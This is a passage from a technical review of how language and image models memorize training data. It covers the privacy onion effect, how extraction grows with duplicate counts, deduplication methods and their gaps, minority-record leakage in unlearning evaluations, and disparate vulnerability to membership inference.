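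Another sign that a rare example is genuine, according to the survey by Li and colleagues, is that separately trained models agree on it more than they do on outliers. This may help where a few similar examples exist. For a true singleton, Feldman's argument still applies, and the training data cannot show whether similar examples will appear again. Someone who knows the dialect could often tell quickly whether the text is genuine.

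### The privacy onion

If a few unusual examples are the most exposed, removing them might be an easy way to protect privacy. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and ranked the images by how often a membership inference attack correctly judged whether each was in the training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images.

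Before the 5,000 images were removed, the attack found 1.5% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It found only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that were to remain, so the expected rate after the removal was also 0.1%. But when the model was retrained without the 5,000, the attack found 0.6% of the remaining images, including some that had previously been safe.

They ruled out several simple explanations:

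- *Measurement noise.* Two independent groups of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- *A smaller dataset.* Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before.
- *Duplicates.* The effect persisted after they had removed 5,275 duplicate images.
- *Limited capacity.* A model might have room to memorize only so many examples, so that removing some makes room for others. But adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 to fill the space did not protect the remaining images.

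The last result suggests that images protect others that resemble them, and further tests supported this. For ten of the newly exposed images, removing all 5,000 raised the attack's average success from 71% to 90% (guessing gives 50%). Removing only the 25 images that most affected each one raised it to 82%. For ten randomly chosen images, removing the 25 most influential raised it only from 67% to 71%.

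This matters for deletion requests because people who learn that their data are exposed are the most likely to ask for removal, which may leave the people whose data most resemble theirs more exposed. For example, if half the writers on a small dialect forum withdraw their posts, the other half might become easier to identify. This is an extrapolation from photographs of animals and vehicles, but it is consistent with the effect being local.

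The percentages may not carry over to other models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this kind of attack is much weaker against models whose developers took standard precautions against overfitting. The attack still ranked examples usefully, although the very top of the ranking changed between runs.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models, measured by extraction. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text in which they had inserted email addresses, once each. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed every address it produced, and fine-tuned again from the start. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds.

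Retraining always changes a model a little, so the researchers also fine-tuned five models on the unaltered data. In all five comparisons, the models retrained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than the models trained on unaltered data. The original model had already given the newly revealed addresses a fairly high probability, so they had been close to extraction before the removal. Unlike in the image study, removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. An audit of such a model finds only what leaks at the time. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, likewise says that audits reveal only the outer layers of the onion because they measure leakage.

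### Fewer retrainings and larger models

Nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times, so recent work either runs retraining experiments at the largest scale a research budget allows or replaces most of the retraining with a cheaper method.

In 2025, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with up to a billion parameters, on as many as 50 million texts each, and used them for membership inference. The most exposed texts tended to be longer and to contain more distinctive words, which suggests that the link between unusual text and exposure holds at this scale. But the chance that the attack would correctly flag a given text varied by about 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), depending on the order of the data and the particular model under attack. Texts that came late in training were more exposed than early ones.

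Other studies compare the model with a single reference model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization as how many fewer bits a trained model needs to encode a text than a reference model trained on much more data. If the reference model gives a text a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the trained model has memorized 60 bits of it. Among web texts, those with the rarest words, often not in English, scored highest. This agrees with the 2021 results, though the comparison is less strict because the reference model had also trained on the same texts.

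Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split the data into two halves and trained a model on each, so that each model serves as the reference for the other's half. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, between 1% and 10% of 2,000 training examples asked for a person's favourite number, which was random and so could only be memorized. The rest were an easy reading task. The model memorized the hard examples more when they were a small minority among the easy ones. Developers usually stop training when the average loss on held-out data is lowest. The majority largely determines when that happens, so stopping early protects the minority least. The favourite numbers are an extreme case, because text in a small language is at least partly predictable.

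One reference model gives a noisy estimate for any one example, so this method works better for comparing groups than for judging a particular person's record. The prefix comparison by Tiwari and colleagues needs no retraining. On the pairs they checked, it had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. That is high enough for screening, but the comparison would misjudge many individual texts.

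For image models, some substitutes for retraining experiments need only one training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses an example's average loss over training, and *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses how sharply the loss curves. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes that these measures have different scales, so their raw numbers are not comparable. Average loss also does little to distinguish rare examples from errors, because both are hard to learn.

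### Dependence without disclosure

A model can depend heavily on a text without reproducing it. In some of the models that Morris and colleagues trained, a simple membership test reached 0.97, where guessing gets about 0.5, but they could not extract any training texts. The gap between dependence and reproduction is even wider for image classifiers, because the score concerns only the label and the model does not output photographs.

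Text with near-copies is easier to extract even though the model depends little on any one copy. Meeus and colleagues suggest detecting this by comparing the most influential training record for a text with the second most influential. In their fine-tuned models, the first was about nine times as influential as the second for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-copies. If a record has a low influence score and a small ratio, its influence may be spread across copies.

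Similar neighbours that are not copies can lower the risk of membership inference and raise the risk of extraction. In the onion study, such neighbours protected an image from membership inference. When Borkar and colleagues added more email addresses to the training data, the addresses already there became easier to extract, by a factor of more than seven in the most extreme case. They also found 177 addresses that a model began to produce only after further training on other text. When they repeated that training without the passages containing the names in those addresses, the model produced only ten of them. An address with an unusual name would have fewer such passages, so it may be harder to extract than one with a common name, even if its presence in the training data is easier to detect.

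## Duplicate counts: what repetition causes and what deduplication removes

Models reproduce passages that are repeated many times in their training data far more often than other passages, so many developers remove the extra copies before training, a step called deduplication. This greatly reduces verbatim extraction, but it doesn't protect a text that appears only once, and it misses many copies with small changes. In a small language, where much of the available text may be scripture or machine-written encyclopedia pages, it can also remove a large part of the data.

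### How extraction grows with the number of copies

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection used to train them. Few passages in a random sample would have had many copies, so the researchers drew 1,000 passages at each of many levels of repetition, from 2 copies to about 900. The share that a model reproduced exactly rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Given a 150-token prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies.

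Model size and prompt length had effects of the same form. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given a 50-token opening and 65% when given a 450-token opening. Few of these passages were predictable enough to complete without memorization. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on different web pages, completed about 6% of them, while the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion completed 40%. These rates are high because the sample contained so much repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

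Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models without prompting them with the start of a passage. On average, a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If output were proportional to the number of copies, it would have appeared only ten times as often. This increase is much steeper than the logarithmic one because the measure is different. The share of passages that a model can complete cannot exceed 100%, whereas the frequency of a passage in unprompted text starts near zero and can increase many times over. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the frequency, whatever the number of copies.

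Counts of natural copies leave some doubt about whether repetition itself causes memorization, because text with many copies often differs in other ways from text with few. When Carlini and colleagues repeated their test on T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to recover than passages with 159 to 196. The group with fewer copies consisted largely of blank space.

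von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, avoided this problem by planting the copies themselves. They took excerpts from old books and divided them into 12 groups of 2,810, balanced so that each group was about equally predictable. Each group then appeared a different number of times, from 1 to 128, in the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model. Extraction was rare at low counts and rose roughly logarithmically after that, so copying itself raises extraction. Even so, the model gave the correct 32-token continuation a probability of at least 0.1% in only about 1% of all the places they tested.

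A second model was trained to fill in gaps within a text, with the gap in a different place in each copy. At low copy counts, less text could be extracted from this model than from the ordinary one, but the amount rose roughly linearly with the number of copies and overtook the ordinary model's at 128. The effect of an extra copy therefore depends on the training method.

The training method also affects how easily a model recalls text with few copies. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) changed the loss to reward confident predictions more strongly. Under ordinary training, the loss on the endings of rare sequences was about 4.4 points higher than on the endings of frequent ones. Under the strongest setting they compared, both groups became easier to recall and the gap narrowed to 2.5 points. Sequences that appeared only once also became easier to recall.

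### Passages with a single copy

Text that appears only once has a low risk of being memorized, but most text appears only once, so the total amount memorized can still be large. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested this in three models whose training data are public. Comma was trained on openly licensed English text, DFM Decoder is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish, and OLMo 3 32B was trained on a collection of mostly web pages. For each collection, they gave the model the openings of 1,000 randomly chosen documents, generated ten continuations of each, and searched the entire collection for matches of at least 50 tokens.

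Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the continuations contained such a match. The table groups the matches by how many times the first 50 tokens of the matching passage appear in the training data.

| Model and collection | Continuations with a match | 1 copy | 2–9 copies | 10–99 copies | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 1,358 | 19% | 24% | 17% | 40% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1,139 | 16% | 24% | 18% | 43% |
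| DFM Decoder, Danish | 1,008 | 22% | 48% | 22% | 8% |
| OLMo 3, web | 901 | 1% | 28% | 24% | 46% |

About a fifth of the matches from Comma, and slightly more of those from the Danish collection, began with text that appears only once. The share of matches in which the whole passage appears only once is larger, at 44% for Comma and 50% for the Danish collection. A standard notice that ends with a different name each time would fit this pattern, because its opening appears many times but the complete notice appears only once. The figure for OLMo 3 is low because its training data often contain several near-identical documents in a row, so few passages appear only once.

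Most of these matches came from some document other than the one in the prompt. A stricter test counts only continuations that reproduce the next 50 tokens of the same document. Comma passed this test for 0.9% of passages with one copy and 48.5% of passages with ten or more. But 938 of the 1,000 passages had one copy and only 26 had ten or more, so at these rates passages with one copy produced about 40% of Comma's successes. In the Danish collection, where their success rate was 0.6%, they produced roughly half.

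These shares are rough because only two of the Danish passages had ten or more copies. Some passages may also have altered copies that an exact count misses. Predictable text is a less likely explanation. Barmina and colleagues cite a test of OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model in the same family as OLMo 3, which reproduced 50-token endings from outside its training data only 0.02% of the time.

Much of the text that leaks in this way is harmless. When the models wrote without a prompt, Comma's long matches were mostly software licences, code and templated pages. Those from the Danish collection were formulaic notices in 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, such as auction announcements and summonses to heirs. When the prompts were everyday sentences, less than 1% of continuations contained a long match.

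A passage that appears only once in the training data seems easiest to extract when the model could already predict much of it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million short passages from each of six collections, and excluded passages that the models could already reproduce. After fine-tuning, a model with 1.4 billion parameters reproduced 0.015% of the passages from general web text, 0.053% from old books and 4.6% from company emails.

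Duplicates and templates explain much of the high rate for emails. But even after removing duplicates, Borkar and colleagues could predict which passages the model would memorize, with an AUC of at least 0.90 in every collection. They used only measurements from before fine-tuning, chiefly how unlikely a passage was under the model and how easily the model could fit it. Similarly, passages that GPT-Neo memorized from few copies tended to be easy to complete.

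This suggests that a single page in a language the model knows poorly is less likely to leak word for word than a single page of formulaic English, even if the first page has a higher counterfactual score.

### Famous books and obscure ones

Extraction can vary widely between texts of the same kind, such as books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much text from 200 books could be extracted from 14 open-weight models. Copyright infringement concerns a particular work, so an average over random passages would not have answered their question.

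The researchers tested overlapping passages along the full length of each book and counted a passage as extractable if the model gave its exact 50-token ending a probability of at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because reaching it takes an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 correct tokens. One quotation from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of 35% in one of the older Llama models, so a user would need about three tries to get it.

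Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, and the exceptions were very popular titles. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book, and Cooper and colleagues used it to generate a nearly perfect copy of the latter.

The likely reason is that famous books have more copies and excerpts online. Outsiders cannot count how many of these Llama was trained on, because its complete training data are not public. An author in a small language is probably safer from this kind of copying than a bestselling English author.

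### Why rare text and repeated text both count as memorized

Extraction depends mainly on how many copies of a text are in the training data. Counterfactual memorization also depends on how unusual the text is, meaning how little similar text the data contain apart from copies. The findings on rare and repeated text are consistent once the number of copies is separated from how unusual the text is.

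| | Typical text | Unusual text |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | An ordinary news report on one website. Extraction is rare, and the counterfactual score is low or moderate. | A ceremonial speech in English and Arabic within a collection of English news. Extraction is rare, but the counterfactual score is high. |
| Many copies or near-copies | An airline advert that a website reuses for hundreds of routes. Extraction is common, and each page has a counterfactual score near zero. | A long software licence or a passage of the Bible. Extraction is common, and each copy has a counterfactual score near zero, but removing all the copies would make a large difference. |

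Minority-language text in a mostly English collection belongs in the right-hand column, but it may be in either row. A forum post in a dialect usually has one copy, while a Bible translation may have dozens.

Deduplication moves a text from the bottom row to the top. It lowers the chance of extraction but raises the counterfactual score of the remaining copy. This hardly matters for a software licence. If three websites had copied a personal letter, deduplication makes the model less likely to reproduce the letter, but the remaining copy influences the model more than any one of the three did before.

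### How software finds copies

Finding duplicates by comparing every document with every other is impractical for a large dataset. C4, a collection of English web pages, has about 360 million documents, or about 65 quadrillion pairs. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two faster methods, one for finding exact copies of a passage and one for finding documents that are nearly the same.

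The exact method works as follows:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. For each position in the sequence, take the text that runs from there to the end, and sort all these texts alphabetically. The sorted list is called a suffix array.
3. Compare each entry with the next one. Two copies of a passage begin with the same words, so sorting puts them side by side.
4. Wherever two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, delete the shared stretch from one of the documents and keep the rest of that document.

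The near-duplicate method compares whole documents. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. If two documents share 90 sequences and each has 10 that the other lacks, *s* is 90/110, or 0.82.

To avoid calculating *s* for every pair, the software gives each document a short numerical signature by a technique called MinHash. The signature has 450 blocks of 20 numbers, and each number agrees between two documents with probability *s*. The software treats two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one block, which happens with probability

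$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

This comes to 2% when *s* is 0.6, 30% when it is 0.7 and 99.5% when it is 0.8. The software then checks each possible match by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. It links the two if these amount to less than a fifth of the longer document's tokens. It then groups linked documents into clusters and keeps one document from each.

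Neither method reliably protects short personal details. Suppose the sentence about the chapel key appears on forty websites, each time on an otherwise different page. The sentence is only 12 tokens long, which is too short for the exact method to remove, and the pages differ too much for the near-duplicate method to match. All forty copies stay in the training data.

### Measured reductions

Lee and colleagues found that 7.2% of the tokens in C4 were in passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared more than once, even though the collection's makers had already removed identical paragraphs. One 61-word passage of advice on wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on two deduplicated versions, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows how much of this output consisted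 of training passages at least 50 tokens long.

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact 50-token copies removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts from the original model and from one trained on data without exact duplicates, then searched them for 400-character passages from the training data. The number of different passages they found fell from 1,427,212 to 68,090, a factor of 21.

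Carlini and colleagues prompted the same models with the openings of training passages and found that deduplication helped less. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the extraction rate fell from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication did not help. Their explanation is that no practical method finds every copy, so when a passage has hundreds of copies, enough may remain for the model to memorize it.

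These three results come from the same small group of models, trained on one collection of English web pages, so they do not show how large the reduction would be elsewhere. The OPT models, also trained on deduplicated data, provide similar evidence. Even the version with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. But OPT's training data differed from the Pile in other ways too, which may account for some of the gap.

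Deduplication does much less to hide whether a text was in the training data than to keep models from reciting it. Kandpal and colleagues tested three membership inference attacks on passages that the models had generated. The strongest attack compares the model with a reference model, and its AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.87 after deduplication. The AUCs of the other two, which use no reference model, fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The passages that a model still recites after deduplication may be unusual ones, which are easier to recognize.

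Kandpal and colleagues also report that all three attacks were close to guessing on passages with a single copy. This is true of the AUC but understates the risk to some of those passages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the strongest attack identified about 10% of single-copy passages, a hundred times as many as guessing would, and up to 60% of passages with many copies. The test covered only single-copy passages that the model had generated by itself, so the 10% figure does not apply to single-copy text in general.

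### What deduplication misses

A medical record or private letter often appears only once in the collection, so deduplication does not remove it. Exact matching also misses duplicates shorter than its length threshold. In a collection of single sentences from news commentary, 90% of the examples had fewer than 50 tokens, so exact matching could not detect them even when they were identical.

Copies with small changes are a larger gap in deduplication. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100 canaries, each a 100-token passage, in a collection of books, with ten copies of each, and fine-tuned a model on the collection. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.90 when the copies were exact, 0.87 when four tokens differed in each copy, and 0.68 when 32 differed. With a single copy, the AUC was 0.59.

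The exact method can miss a copy with only four changed tokens. If one token changes in each quarter of a 100-token passage, the longest stretch that still matches the original is at most 48 tokens, below the threshold of 50.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorization compared with an exact one. In four models from different developers, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. These figures come from membership inference, but Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern for approximate extraction.

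Altered copies are common in real training data. In the Pile, almost 30% of the passages with exact copies also had at least one version that differed by no more than four tokens. In SlimPajama, another large collection, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average about 3,000 further versions with up to a tenth of their tokens changed, even though the collection had already gone through document-level deduplication. Exact counts can therefore understate how often a model has trained on a passage.

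Both methods miss translations, because a text and its translation share few sequences of words. This probably matters little for verbatim extraction. Shilov and colleagues found that an altered copy adds to memorization mainly through the tokens it shares with the original, and that preserving the meaning makes only a small difference. A German translation should therefore barely help a model recite a Faroese text. But names, dates and telephone numbers often stay the same in translation. If a village newsletter appears in two languages, a resident's telephone number appears twice, and deduplication leaves both copies in the training data. Shilov and colleagues did not test translated personal details, so the size of this effect is unknown.

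The settings may also suit English better than other languages. Lee and colleagues worked only with English collections, although they expected other languages to benefit similarly. Tokenizers designed mainly for English split the words of many small languages into more tokens, so the 50-token threshold might cover only ten or fifteen words instead of about 25. The exact method would then delete greetings, legal formulas and prayers that people repeat naturally. In a language without a standard spelling, deduplication can instead miss duplicates, because two spellings of the same text can look like different documents.

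### Scripture and bot-written pages

In the earlier example, a language's only Bible translation is on thirty websites. If the translation has 750,000 words and the language has another 250,000 words of news and forum posts, each appearing once, perfect deduplication would reduce the collection from 22.75 million words to one million. It would remove no information, and it should make the verses much harder to extract. The news and forum posts would grow from about 1% of the text to 25%, so the model would learn more from the way people write today. But if the developer then repeated the whole collection to restore its former size, each forum post would appear about 23 times instead of once.

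Real copies of scripture are less uniform. One site may print verse numbers that another leaves out, which interrupts the stretches of matching text. Shilov and colleagues found that a copy with one random token inserted after every 20 tokens still contributed 0.83 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. The exact method may therefore miss copies with verse numbers that the model still memorizes. The near-duplicate method would do better if both sites put the same chapters on each page, but not if one site's pages each hold a chapter and the other's hold a whole book.

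The exact method can also damage other documents. If a sermon quotes a long passage of scripture, the software may delete the quotation and leave the preacher's comments without it. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about attributions, which often recur across documents, so deduplication could remove them and leave the text they belong to. Such losses are a tiny part of the data in English, but in a language where most texts quote the same book, they could affect a large share of the original writing.

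Most articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia come from a program that filled in templates about places and species. Lee and colleagues classed only 0.39% of English Wikipedia pages as near-duplicates, and most of those they examined were automatically generated, such as pages of sports results.

Whether the near-duplicate method removes such pages depends heavily on their length. Two 40-word pages about different villages might differ in four widely spaced words. If each word counts as one token, each difference changes five of the 36 five-word sequences in a page, so the pages share only 16 of 56 distinct sequences. Their similarity is 0.29, and the method will almost certainly keep both. Two 200-word pages with four such differences have a similarity of 0.81, and the method will almost certainly link them.

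Linked pages form chains, so pages about thousands of villages could end up in one cluster, from which deduplication would keep a single page. The largest cluster that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 documents. Removing the copies would stop the model from reproducing the template, which is harmless to reproduce, but would also delete village names and populations that may appear nowhere else in the language. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication did not make their models worse at predicting English text on average, but did make them worse at predicting new text that had near-duplicates in the original training data. In a language whose text is largely template pages, that could be most of the text.

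## Attack studies: whether minority records leak more

An attack study measures how easily an outsider can identify or recover the records a model was trained on. Membership inference usually succeeds more often on rare records than on common ones. However, some demographic minorities are no more exposed than the majority, and flaws in the tests probably account for part of the gaps that researchers report.

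### Emails with rare area codes

The most detailed test on language models comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a person's data from a trained model without retraining it. Researchers usually evaluate an unlearning method by removing randomly chosen records and comparing the result with a model retrained without them. Wei, Li and colleagues argue in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) that this evaluation underestimates the risk to rare records, because a random sample seldom contains any.

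They worked mainly with the Enron collection, which contains about 536,000 emails from a US energy company. The Houston area code, 713, appears in it 135,307 times. The Allentown code, 484, appears once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for five epochs on 10,000 short excerpts, and tested the removal of three different sets of 100:

- *Random:* emails with phone numbers, chosen at random.
- *Canary:* the same emails, with each area code changed to 484.
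- *Minority:* real emails with the rarest area codes.

To score the leakage, they ran a membership inference attack that tries to tell the removed emails from emails outside the training data. They ran it on the unlearned model and again on a model retrained without the removed emails, and compared the two AUCs:

$$\text{privacy leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

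A score of zero means the attack does no better than it would if the model had never trained on the emails. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, a score of 0.19 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, and a score of 0.34 corresponds to an AUC of 0.67.

The table gives the scores before any unlearning. The first attack uses the model's loss on the whole excerpt. The second divides that loss by the excerpt's compressed size, to allow for repetitive text. The third uses only the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

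| Model and attack | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, loss | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, loss and compression | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.064 |
| GPT-2, least likely tokens | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| Llama-2 7B, loss | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama-2 7B, loss and compression | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.067 |
| Llama-2 7B, least likely tokens | 0.076 | 0.115 | 0.179 |

The canary and minority sets scored higher than the random set in every row. Wei and colleagues found the same order before unlearning when they used rare email domains instead of area codes, and when they used rare years in European Court of Human Rights cases. The gap was smaller for the court cases, where the random set scored 0.198 with GPT-2 and the loss attack, and the other two sets scored 0.247 and 0.263.

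The study then tested seven unlearning methods. One of them, which retrains only the last three layers of the model, looked almost perfect on GPT-2 when the emails removed were random, with a loss-based score of 0.027, but the score for minority emails was 0.124. A developer who tested only random removals would have concluded that the method worked.

Wei and colleagues therefore propose a minority-aware protocol. The tester runs all three removal sets and reports the score furthest from zero and the model's worst perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. Under this protocol, Langevin unlearning, which adds random noise during both training and unlearning, best balanced privacy and usefulness. But the unlearning step did little. On GPT-2, it lowered the worst score for the attack on the least likely tokens only from 0.268, after noisy training alone, to 0.264.

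### Reversals after unlearning

For Llama-2 on the phone-number data, the gap sometimes reverses after unlearning. Some of these scores are negative, meaning the attack's AUC is lower on the unlearned model than on the retrained one. This usually happens when unlearning has made the model abnormally bad at predicting the removed emails. Wei and colleagues count this as leakage too, because it also distinguishes the model from one that never trained on those emails, so they compare the scores by their distance from zero.

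By that standard, the random set leaked more in 12 of the 48 comparisons with the canary or minority set. The table shows all of them.

| Unlearning method and attack | Random | Canary | Minority | Sets that leaked less than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, loss | −0.242 | −0.084 | −0.055 | Both |
| Random labels, least likely tokens | −0.123 | −0.073 | 0.012 | Both |
| Gradient ascent, loss | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 | Both |
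| Gradient ascent, least likely tokens | −0.625 | −0.459 | −0.517 | Both |
| NegGrad+, loss | −0.074 | −0.184 | −0.040 | Minority |
| NegGrad+, loss and compression | −0.021 | −0.048 | −0.002 | Minority |
| NegGrad+, least likely tokens | −0.069 | −0.271 | −0.057 | Minority |
| SCRUB, least likely tokens | 0.074 | −0.031 | 0.177 | Canary |

All four methods in this table push the model away from what it learned from the removed emails. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses training on those emails. These methods can overshoot, in which case the score reflects damage from unlearning more than memorization. Neither the original model nor the three methods that never train on the removed emails produced reversals on this dataset. The reversals are therefore weak evidence against the claim that models memorize rare records more. They do show that an unlearning method can leave more obvious traces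 of ordinary records than of rare ones.

### What the canaries measure

The canary set differs from the random set only in the area code, which was meant to isolate the effect of rarity. But all 100 canaries have the same code, 484, so once they are in the training data, it appears in about one email in a hundred and is no longer rare. The model can learn the code from any of them.

The test also removes all 100 canaries together, so it measures what the model learned from the whole group. The counterfactual score of a single canary could be much lower, as with the copies of a Bible translation. A better test would give each canary a different rare code.

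The minority set avoids this problem because its codes are rare in the original data. But its emails may differ from the random ones in more than their area codes, and the effects of those differences are hard to separate from the effect of rarity. The differences clearly matter in the email-domain experiment, where GPT-2's loss-based score for the minority set was 1.145 before unlearning. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the retrained model's AUC must have been below 0.47. The minority emails were therefore already harder to predict than the comparison emails for a model that had never trained on them.

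A low starting point also inflates the score. An increase in AUC from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a score of 0.4, but the same increase from 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.5. Part of the gap between minority and random emails may come from the formula. Wei and colleagues also used a single random seed, so the size of the gap in any one row is uncertain, and the agreement across three datasets and two models is more convincing.

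The study defines a minority as any under-represented group of records that share a value, demographic or otherwise. A person with an Allentown phone number does not necessarily belong to a minority community, and the experiment did not compare minority communities.

### When demographic groups differ

Research on classifiers does compare demographic groups. Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues (2019), in *Disparate Vulnerability*, found that membership inference can succeed against particular groups even when it looks no better than guessing across the whole population. In a later version of this work, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out when this happens. They define the vulnerability of a group *z* as

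$$V_z = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid z] - 1$$

where half the records the attacker sees are members. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. They proved that for the best possible attacker who knows each person's group, this equals the total variation distance between the model's behaviour on the group's training records and its behaviour on new records from the same group. That distance is the largest difference in probability that the two sets of records give to any outcome. Groups are unequally vulnerable when it differs between them.

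Suppose the attacker sees only whether each prediction is right. If the model is right about 95% of a large group's training records and 93% of its new records, the group's vulnerability is 0.02, and the attacker correctly guesses whether a record was in the training data 51% of the time. If the figures for a small group are 99% and 85%, its vulnerability is 0.14, and the attacker is right 57% of the time. An attacker who also sees the model's confidence may do better, because losses on training and new records can be distributed differently even when their averages are the same.

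The gap tends to be wider for small groups because each record has more influence. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, estimate how much adding record *i* to the training data changes the model's output for that record:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n} \times \frac{n}{n_g} \times c_i = \frac{c_i}{n_g}$$

Here *n* is the number of training records and *n_g* is the number from the person's group. The first factor reflects that the record is one of *n*. The second reflects that the group supplies only a share *n_g*/*n* of the evidence about the parameters that matter for it, so each of its records moves those parameters further. The term *c_i* depends on the particular record. If two records have the same *c_i*, a record from a group of 100 changes the model's output 100 times as much as a record from a group of 10,000.

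This requires the model's predictions for the group to depend mainly on the group's own records, for example because its members' features differ from everyone else's. If the group closely resembles the majority, the majority's records also shape those predictions, and the group's size matters less.

Suleymanov and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on six real datasets about subjects such as credit, law school admissions and medical spending. They report that minority subgroups leaked more in all six. Methods that make a model's decisions fairer lowered the leakage for some groups and raised it for others.

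### Why small groups can look too vulnerable

Kulynych and colleagues found significant differences between groups in realistic models, but warn that naive use of existing attacks can exaggerate them. One reason is that chance affects results more in small samples. Suppose an attack gives every record a random score, and the tester then chooses the threshold that best separates members from non-members. With 1,000 of each, this worthless attack will appear to be right about 51% of the time on average, and with ten of each, about 62%.

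This bias may affect the results of Suleymanov and colleagues, who checked their main attack with two threshold attacks that choose the threshold on the same records they score. Averaging over 20 runs reduces random error but not the bias. The bias matters most for their smallest dataset, which has 1,000 credit records split between training and testing and then among four subgroups. In the larger datasets, which have up to about 30,000 records, it should be small except in the rarest subgroups. A tester can avoid it by choosing the threshold on separate records.

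### Explanations that reveal training records

Some systems explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) points out that such explanations can directly reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. An attacker submits the record and checks whether the explanation includes it. This is closely related to counterfactual memorization, because a record appears in its own explanation when removing it from training would change the model's prediction for it more than removing almost any other record would.

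The table shows how often a training record was revealed when the system displayed only the most influential record. The first dataset contains photographs of dogs and fish, the second contains hospital records, and the third, called Adult, contains personal records that a model uses to predict income.

| Dataset and group | Share of the data | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish, all | 100% | 16% |
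| Birds | 0.6% | 64% |
| Lionfish | 1% | 9% |
| Hospital, all | 100% | 33% |
| Children up to age 10 | 0.2% | 61% |
| Hispanic patients | 2% | 40% |
| African American patients | 19% | 36% |
| Caucasian patients | 75% | 32% |
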